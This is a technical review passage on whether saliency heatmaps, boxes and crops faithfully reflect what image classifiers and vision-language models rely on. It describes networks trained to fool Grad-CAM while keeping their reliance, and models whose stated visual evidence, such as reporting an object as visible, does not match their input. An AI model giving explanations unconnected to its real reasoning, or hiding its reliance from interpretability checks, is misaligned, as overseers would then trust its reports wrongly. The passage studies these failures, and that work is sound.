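Both overlap scores improved for every tumour type, but the removal scores show no general gain in faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the five groups of patients. Both scores also rose by 0.05, which would happen if the new network gave higher probabilities to partly erased images regardless of how the heatmap ranked the pixels. Removing pixels in random order on both networks would test this explanation.

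The averages also don't show the large differences between tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. Since the overall deletion score worsened, deletion must have worsened for at least one of the other types.

Both networks identified pituitary tumours correctly in over 94% of cases, yet even with the consistency loss, the highest point of the heatmap lay inside the tumour in only 12.67% of images. Earlier research had shown that information outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, partly predicts the tumour type in this dataset. If the networks used that information, moving the heatmap into the tumour could make it less faithful.

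The experiment used only one dataset, one random seed, one network design and one heatmap method. Akter and colleagues showed examples of consistency, the property that the loss targets, but did not measure it. Some training crops covered as little as 8% of the image, so they could have left out the whole tumour.

### How a heatmap can move while the decision stays

Shrikumar and colleagues showed with their two-input network that a gradient can be zero at a feature the network relies on heavily. Suppose a tube's brightness $t$ is always 0 (absent) or 1 (present) in the training images, and a classifier adds $0.8t$ to its score. The gradient with respect to $t$ is 0.8, and a guidance loss penalises it. Now suppose training changes the classifier so that the amount it adds is 0 when $t$ is below 0.25, rises steadily to 0.8 as $t$ goes from 0.25 to 0.75, and stays at 0.8 above that. The gradient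 is now zero at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, so the penalty disappears. But every training image gets the same score as before, and removing the tube still lowers the score by 0.8.

With Grad-CAM, a network can also fit the annotation while still relying on the tube. Each cell of a late feature map can depend on a wide area of the image, so the network can carry information about the tube into a cell at the lesion's position. The heatmap then marks the lesion because the network stores the information there, even though it came from the tube.

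*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that real networks can do this on a large scale. Earlier attacks had changed heatmaps by slightly altering each image, but Heo and colleagues altered the network instead. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training them with the classification loss plus a penalty on the heatmap, the same kind of joint loss that guidance uses. One of their penalties is the squared difference between the heatmap and a fixed mask marking the frame of the image, where there is usually nothing of interest.

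For one network, this penalty moved the Grad-CAM heatmap to the frame in 97.3% of 10,000 test images by the paper's criterion, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. Another penalty swapped the heatmaps of two classes, so that the heatmap for "African elephant" marked a fire engine elsewhere in the picture. In an example with census data, an income classifier's heatmap stopped marking race and sex, while its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

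Heo and colleagues tested whether a network still relied on the same pixels after being trained with a penalty that suppressed, in its heatmap, the areas Grad-CAM had originally ranked highest. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original heatmap, the output fell almost equally in the original and the altered network. When they used the new heatmap's order, the output fell less than with a random order. The altered network was thus still relying on much the same pixels as before, and its new heatmap was a worse guide to them than a random order.

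The optimiser responds only to the loss, whether the aim is to deceive, as it was for Heo and colleagues, or to improve the model, as it is for people who use guidance. If a spurious feature predicts the training labels perfectly, the classification loss doesn't push the network to stop using it. The network can reduce the heatmap penalty by relying on something else or by changing its gradients while still relying on the feature, and the joint loss doesn't favour the first over the second. The Waterbirds-100 results show that guidance can change what a network relies on, but whether it has done so in a particular network has to be tested.

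### Masks from a segmentation model

Recent methods avoid much of the manual work of annotation by generating the guiding masks automatically. *Learning To Focus* (Hossain, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses masks from Medical SAM3, a segmentation model that takes a text prompt such as "lungs". The model often outlined only one lung when given a single prompt for the whole X-ray, so Hossain and colleagues split the image into patches, prompted the model for each patch and merged the results.

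Because such masks are rough, their loss does not require the heatmap to match them. It compares the heatmap's average score inside the mask, $A_{\text{in}}$, with its average outside, $A_{\text{out}}$, and applies the penalty

$$\max(0,\; A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}}).$$

This lets the classifier use context as long as the background doesn't dominate. Hossain and colleagues also treat Grad-CAM's channel weights as fixed when they compute the penalty's effect on the network, so training can't reduce the penalty by adjusting them directly, though it can still change the feature maps.

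Using averages makes the penalty lenient. Heatmap B puts 80% of its total on the tube. If the mask covers only the lesion, the average inside is 2% per pixel, while the average outside is 80% over 90 pixels, or 0.9% per pixel. The penalty is zero, although the classifier relies four times as much on the tube as on the lesion. A mask of the lungs would make the penalty even more lenient, because a tube lying across a lung would count as part of the anatomy.

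Hossain and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, with blacking out everything outside the mask, and with a loss that aligns heatmaps to masks pixel by pixel. Their method had the highest accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons across six datasets and three network designs. With one network, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.5% on skin lesions and from 80.6% to 88.3% on a large set of chest X-rays. Blacking out the background lowered accuracy on skin lesions to 76.9%, which suggests that the surroundings contained useful evidence, although the rough masks may also have removed parts of the lesion.

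Some of the differences are tiny. On a set of breast ultrasound images, accuracy was 86.73% (85 of 98 correct) without the penalty and between 85.71% (84 correct) and 87.76% (86 correct) with it, depending on the penalty's strength.

The classifiers were also more robust to blurred, noisy, brighter or higher-contrast X-rays. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to less reliance on the background, but those changes affect the whole image, including the anatomy. To test their explanation, they could replace only the background and compare how much each classifier's output changes.

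They acknowledge that the method assumes a single, well-defined target. In microscope images of tumours, for example, it isn't clear whether the tissue around the tumour should count as relevant. A prompt that is too narrow would then repeat the problem with the pneumothorax masks, and no expert would have the chance to notice it, because none would have drawn the mask.

### Telling changed reliance from a changed picture

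Worst-group accuracy is the most useful check when the spurious feature and the label disagree in some test images. For pneumothorax, this means comparing robust AUROC before and after guidance. But the score can also improve because the network gets better at recognising the lesion, even if it uses the tube as much as before. When Chang and colleagues tested methods on nine broad classes of object, the method with the highest accuracy on misleading backgrounds was not the one that relied on them least.

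They measured reliance on the background directly by swapping each background for one typical of another class and recording how much that class's probability rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training, 9.9 with the heatmap penalty and 7.4 with training on images with the objects removed. By this measure, the heatmap penalty hardly changed the networks' reliance.

Removal tests do the same for a feature that someone can cover. The tester needs to remove the same pixels from both networks, because choosing them from each network's own heatmap would change both the network and the pixels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering the tube lowers the median probability of pneumothorax from 0.91 to 0.48 before guidance. If it falls only from 0.90 to 0.86 afterwards, about as much as when the tester covers a random patch, the network has largely stopped relying on the tube.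 If it still falls to 0.50 while the Grad-CAM heatmap no longer marks the tube, guidance has changed the heatmap without much reducing the network's reliance on the tube. When nobody knows which feature to cover, the tester can follow Heo and colleagues and remove pixels from both networks in the order given by the heatmap from before guidance.

Heatmap scores are more informative when training did not optimise the heatmap. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared bird classifiers that had first learned either to write captions or to assign labels, with no heatmap loss in either training stage. After caption training, the heatmaps overlapped more with the birds' annotated parts. In a separately reported test, removing the highest-ranked patches also reduced confidence more.

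A guided network can be checked with a heatmap method that played no part in its training. In the network whose Grad-CAM heatmaps had moved to the frame in 97.3% of images, two other methods almost never showed the same shift, so comparing them with Grad-CAM would have exposed the manipulation. But methods that depend on gradients can all change together. In another network, a simple gradient map moved to the frame in 92.1% of images although training had targeted only Grad-CAM. Chang and colleagues penalised plain gradients and used a different method to measure overlap with the annotation, and overlap still rose while accuracy on wrong backgrounds fell. Disagreement between two methods is therefore a good reason to distrust the guided heatmap, but agreement proves little unless the second method runs the network on altered images, as an occlusion map does.

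## Checking the boxes and masks that vision-language models give as evidence

Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model can generate a location itself. Asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, it may reply "yes" and add a box around the top of the left lung. A reader may draw two different conclusions from this, that the box helped the model reach its answer or that the answer depends on what is inside the box. The second can be true without the first, because a model may answer from the collapsed lung and only then draw a box around it. The box then marks the right evidence but played no part in the answer.

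### Three ways to produce a location

The simplest form is a box written as text, usually as four numbers. The model computes each piece of its reply from the image, the question and what it has already written, so a box can influence the answer only if it comes first. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares prompts that ask for the answer first with prompts that ask for the location first, and *GRIT* (2025) trains models to write boxes in the middle of their reasoning. Coordinates can help the model only by keeping track of places it has already found, because they don't give it a new view of the image.

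In the second form, the model chooses a box, software crops and enlarges that part of the image, and the model receives the result before it continues. Researchers call this "thinking with images". The crop's pixels can influence the answer, and they may show details too small to make out in the whole image.

The third form began with LISA, a 2023 model. *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (2025), a survey, describes it as the first to produce masks from requests that need reasoning. LISA's vocabulary includes a special token that signals a mask. *Reasoning to Attend* (2024) explains that when the model outputs this token, the system passes the model's internal vector at that point through a small network and then to a separate mask decoder. The decoder combines the vector with image features to produce the mask.

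LISA typically replies "It is" followed by a token that a decoder turns into a mask, so the mask is the answer, and a tester can examine it like any other segmentation model's mask. *LISA++* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) places masks inside ordinary conversation, where the reply also makes claims in words, and this raises the question of whether the mask influenced those claims. LISA doesn't feed the mask back to the language model, so editing the mask can't change the words. Words after the token can depend on the internal vector the decoder used to make the mask, but that vector may contain much that the mask doesn't show.

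Later systems mostly changed when and how the mask is produced. *AnchorSeg* (2026) lists one system that can reject a request for an object that isn't in the image, and another that checks whether the object exists before segmenting it.

### Right answers and right boxes

The obvious check is to count how often right answers come with right boxes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

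| | Right box | Wrong box |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong answer | 8 | 12 |

If correct answers and correct boxes were unrelated, we would expect both on only 64 questions, so the two are clearly correlated. But this table could come from a model that reads its answer from the boxed area, or from one that answers from the whole image and draws the box separately. The second model could produce the same correlation because both tasks are easy when the object is large and hard when it is tiny. Replacing each model's box with a random one would distinguish them, because only the first would lose accuracy.

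*Grounded Chain-of-Thought* measures this kind of agreement as consistency. It also reports that a 38-billion-parameter version of one model answered questions about objects 5.5% better than the 8-billion-parameter version, but its boxes were 0.3% worse. *GRIT* measures agreement between boxes and text by asking GPT-4o which of two sets of boxes better matches the written reasoning. A high score shows that the boxes fit the text, but both could be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

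Cases where the answer is right but the box is wrong are more informative. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Pixel-Reasoner, an open model that crops images, on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. It used crops on 183 of them and answered 160 correctly. GPT-4o, given only the crops, answered 75. So for at least 85 of Pixel-Reasoner's correct answers, GPT-4o couldn't answer from the crops alone, and a manual check gave nearly the same figure. Pixel-Reasoner probably got most of those 85 answers from the whole image, but the count doesn't show whether it used the crops that were good enough to answer from.

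### Replacing the evidence

To find out, a tester changes the evidence and records how often the answer changes. Three edits answer different questions:

| Edit | If the answer often changes | If it rarely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the box or crop for a random or wrong one, leaving the original image intact | The box or crop influences the answer | The model can answer without it |
| Blank the marked region in the original image and in any crop | The answer depends on that region | The evidence is elsewhere, or the question needs no image |
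| Blank everything else | The model also uses the surroundings | The region is enough |

A box written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so the first edit is pointless. The other two can still show that the box marks evidence the answer depends on. The usual problems with blanked regions apply, so the tester also needs to blank a random region of equal size, as *AnswerMap* does.

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, replace each coordinate as soon as the model writes it and let the model continue from the false one. The timing matters because the model may go on to state in words what the coordinates show. In their example, a model writes down the coordinates of two objects and adds that A is therefore to the left of B. If the tester scrambles the coordinates only after that, the model can still answer from the sentence about left and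 right.

As well as the change in accuracy, the tester should count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. If an edit turns ten right answers wrong and nine wrong answers right, the number of right answers falls by only one, although 19 answers have changed. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the tester also needs to know how often they change without an edit.

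### What happens when the crops are wrong

Liu and colleagues replaced the crops of Pixel-Reasoner and DeepEyes, a similar model, with crops that barely overlapped the originals. On V\*, DeepEyes lost a net two correct answers out of 191 and Pixel-Reasoner three out of 183. Inserting mistakes into the models' written reasoning instead caused net losses of 25 for DeepEyes and 15 for Pixel-Reasoner. On HR-Bench, whose images have even higher resolution, the replacement crops changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Replacing the crops with noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, also had little effect.

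This test probably understates the influence of the crops, because the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed. If the model had written "the umbrella is red" after looking at the original crop, that sentence was still there after the swap. Swapping one useless crop for another would also have little effect, even if the model examined every crop.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoid the first problem by returning a random crop whenever the model asks for one, so that everything it writes afterwards can respond to the wrong image. They tested six models on five sets of questions. These are the accuracies on V\*:

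| Model | No cropping | Its own crops | Random crops | Reached the limit on crops when given random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Replacing DeepEyes's own crops with random ones or removing them made almost no difference. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models clearly responded to the crops' content. Their reasoning often included statements that the crop was not the one requested, followed by more crop requests until they reached the limit. Requiring an answer at that point recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

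The size of these drops doesn't measure how much useful evidence the crops contain. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% without any cropping, only 5.5 points below its score with its own crops. If random crops had only deprived it of extra detail, its score should have stayed near 82%. The fall to 23.6% shows that wrong crops can make the model fail on questions it could answer without cropping. This is a form of reliance, but it differs from needing the right crop to answer.

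To measure a single crop's contribution, Wang and colleagues stopped the model just after it had received the crop and read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They computed

$$\text{visual evidence gain} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}},$$

with the same preceding text in both cases. In DeepEyes, $g$ rose by 0.412 on average after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. Most of the increase therefore came from having asked for a crop at all. In Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so the content of the crop made nearly all the difference. But 64% of that model's requests came when $g$ was already above 0.95, and those crops contributed almost nothing.

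Wang and colleagues also sorted the replies into groups. In one group, the model was not already confident, at least one crop moved it towards the correct answer, and it stopped requesting crops in time. This group made up 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies on V\* and accounted for all of its gain from cropping. This result is partly built into the method, because they used the correct answer to decide which crops had helped.

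*VGR* (2025) reports a clearer dependence on the chosen region in a model that reuses stored features of that region instead of taking a new crop. When the features came from a random region, performance fell substantially, and accuracy on V\* was 37.4%. Also randomising the written coordinates changed the scores by at most 0.4 points on each of six datasets, so this model seems to have used the region's features much more than the coordinates.

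### Descriptions of crops that don't match them

A model's remarks about a crop are also poor evidence that it used the crop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the first crop on V\* with one that definitely did or did not contain the object in question. They then checked whether the next reasoning step correctly stated that the object was visible.

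| Model | Wrongly reported the object as visible | Wrongly reported it as missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes almost always reported that the object was visible in its crop, so a reader would learn nothing from that report. CodeV was biased towards reporting that the object was not visible. The test examines only the reasoning text, so it can't show by itself how much the final answer depended on the crop, but the DeepEyes result is consistent with the random-crop results.

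Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the habit developed. Accuracy on V\* without cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate of falsely reporting the object as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that many training questions didn't require a crop. A model that can answer from the whole image gets the same reward whether or not it uses the crop, so training on those questions doesn't teach it to use the crop.

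All of these are open models, and most are small. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't replace the intermediate crops or read the answer probabilities in closed models such as OpenAI's o3, so the results may not hold for those models.

### When coordinates help

Yan and colleagues found that models relied little on boxes and points written as text, except in counting. They tested TreeVGR and iVGR, two models that write coordinates while reasoning. Randomising every coordinate lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on two sets of spatial questions and on V\*. On CountQA, a counting test, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for TreeVGR and 2.6 for iVGR.

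Yan and colleagues think coordinates are useful when words can't pick out the object. "The red car" is enough to identify one car, but someone counting 40 identical shapes needs another way to keep track of which ones they have counted. In one experiment, they trained models to follow a tangled wire from one end to the other. The model that wrote coordinates was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 24.4% for one that described positions in words. When the researchers added text labels to the picture, the model that used words did better.

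A model can also rely on its coordinates without benefiting from them. Yan and colleagues trained a model that scored 3.6 points lower on a set of spatial questions when they randomised its coordinates. Even with correct coordinates, it did no better on those questions than a model trained to reason in words alone.

### Rewarding better boxes

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several replies to each question, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually depends on whether the answer is right. Some researchers also reward accurate locations, measured for example by how much the model's boxes overlap with annotated ones.

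Such a reward has the same weakness as a penalty on heatmaps. Suppose a reply earns 1 point for the right answer and up to 1 more for the box. A model that uses the box to answer gets the same total as one that answers from the whole image and then draws an equally good box. The reward therefore trains the model to draw better boxes but doesn't directly train it to use them when answering.

*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), which introduced TreeVGR, used a reward of this kind. Accuracy and box overlap both rose on the paper's own benchmark, and the paper concludes that precise reasoning pathways are critical for good performance. But both could have risen without the answers depending on the boxes. Yan and colleagues tested two versions of the model, apparently from before and after reinforcement learning. Random coordinates made little difference to either version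 on the spatial questions and V\*. On CountQA, the loss from random coordinates grew from 0.2 to 3.2 points, so reliance on the boxes did increase there. But that stage of training also rewarded correct answers, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two rewards.

*CodeV* (2025) trains a model by rewarding relevant crops and penalising large, uninformative ones. Yet when Zhao and colleagues gave the trained model a crop that contained the object, the model usually wrote in its reasoning that the object was missing. Learning where to crop had evidently not taught it to describe the contents of a crop correctly. Comparing CodeV with a version trained without the crop reward would show whether the reward reduced or increased these errors.

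Liu and colleagues rewarded crops from which another model could answer the question, with a larger reward for smaller crops. Without the preference for small crops, the model learned to select very large areas, sometimes the entire image. With it, GPT-4o could answer 76% of V\* questions from the crops alone, compared with 41% for Pixel-Reasoner's crops. The effect on reliance was much smaller. Replacing the crops led to a net loss of seven correct answers out of 191, compared with three out of 183 for Pixel-Reasoner. The new model's loss was statistically significant on V\* but not in the overall HR-Bench results. Even this small increase may be due to better crops rather than greater reliance, because replacing a good crop with a bad one removes more information than replacing one bad crop with another.

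The best evidence that accurate locations can change how much a model relies on them comes from ordinary training on worked examples. Yan and colleagues made a growing share of the coordinates in their training examples random. The trained model lost 3.6 points in their coordinate test when none of the training coordinates were random, and 0.15 when all of them were. Reliance also depended on the wording of the examples, as a model that had learned to write "Let's look at" before a coordinate relied on it more than one that had learned to append coordinates to object names.

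Other methods reward the model for responding correctly when evidence is missing. *DeFacto* (2025) masks the relevant regions in some training images and expects the model to answer "unknown". A model could learn to give that answer whenever it detects a mask, whatever the mask covers. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by also including images in which the same kind of edit covers an irrelevant area, so the original answer is still correct.

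The method does not reward box accuracy. It selects questions that the current model answers more accurately when given the correct crop, and it rewards answering without a crop when the model can do so reliably. The resulting model correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. This fell to 91.9% without the selection and the extra reward, and to 51.9% without an initial stage of 1,000 worked examples. Some of those examples showed a model recovering after its first crop had missed the object, which may explain the larger drop.

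Higher accuracy after training with a cropping tool doesn't show that a model has learned to use the tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on six benchmarks throughout training, with and without the tool. They found that most of the improvement also appeared without it. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the tool and from 68% to 77% without it, nine of the ten points gained would be available without cropping. Training also reduced the errors that the tool caused, but did little to help the models use crops to fix answers they would have got wrong without them.

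### What a visible crop is good for

Zhao and colleagues note that some methods train a model on enlarged images so that it no longer needs to crop when people use it. Such a model may be just as accurate, but it doesn't give people a crop that shows what it selected. A radiologist who asks about a nodule and sees a crop of a rib knows that the stated evidence doesn't support the answer, and can look for themselves. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for high-stakes uses, even though they found that more faithful reasoning wasn't consistently more accurate.

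This benefit doesn't require the model to have relied on the crop. The crop is much weaker as an explanation of the model, because the whole image normally stays in the input alongside it and the model can base its answer on any part of that image.

A designer can remove this route by giving the crop and the question to a second model that never receives the whole image. This has drawbacks similar to those of a classifier that receives only a mask. Human annotators found enough evidence in the crops from Liu and colleagues' trained model for 94% of the V\* questions about a single object's attributes, but for only 38% of those about objects' relative positions. The first model could also pass on information through its choice of crop, for instance by selecting the left lung whenever it has detected a pneumothorax.
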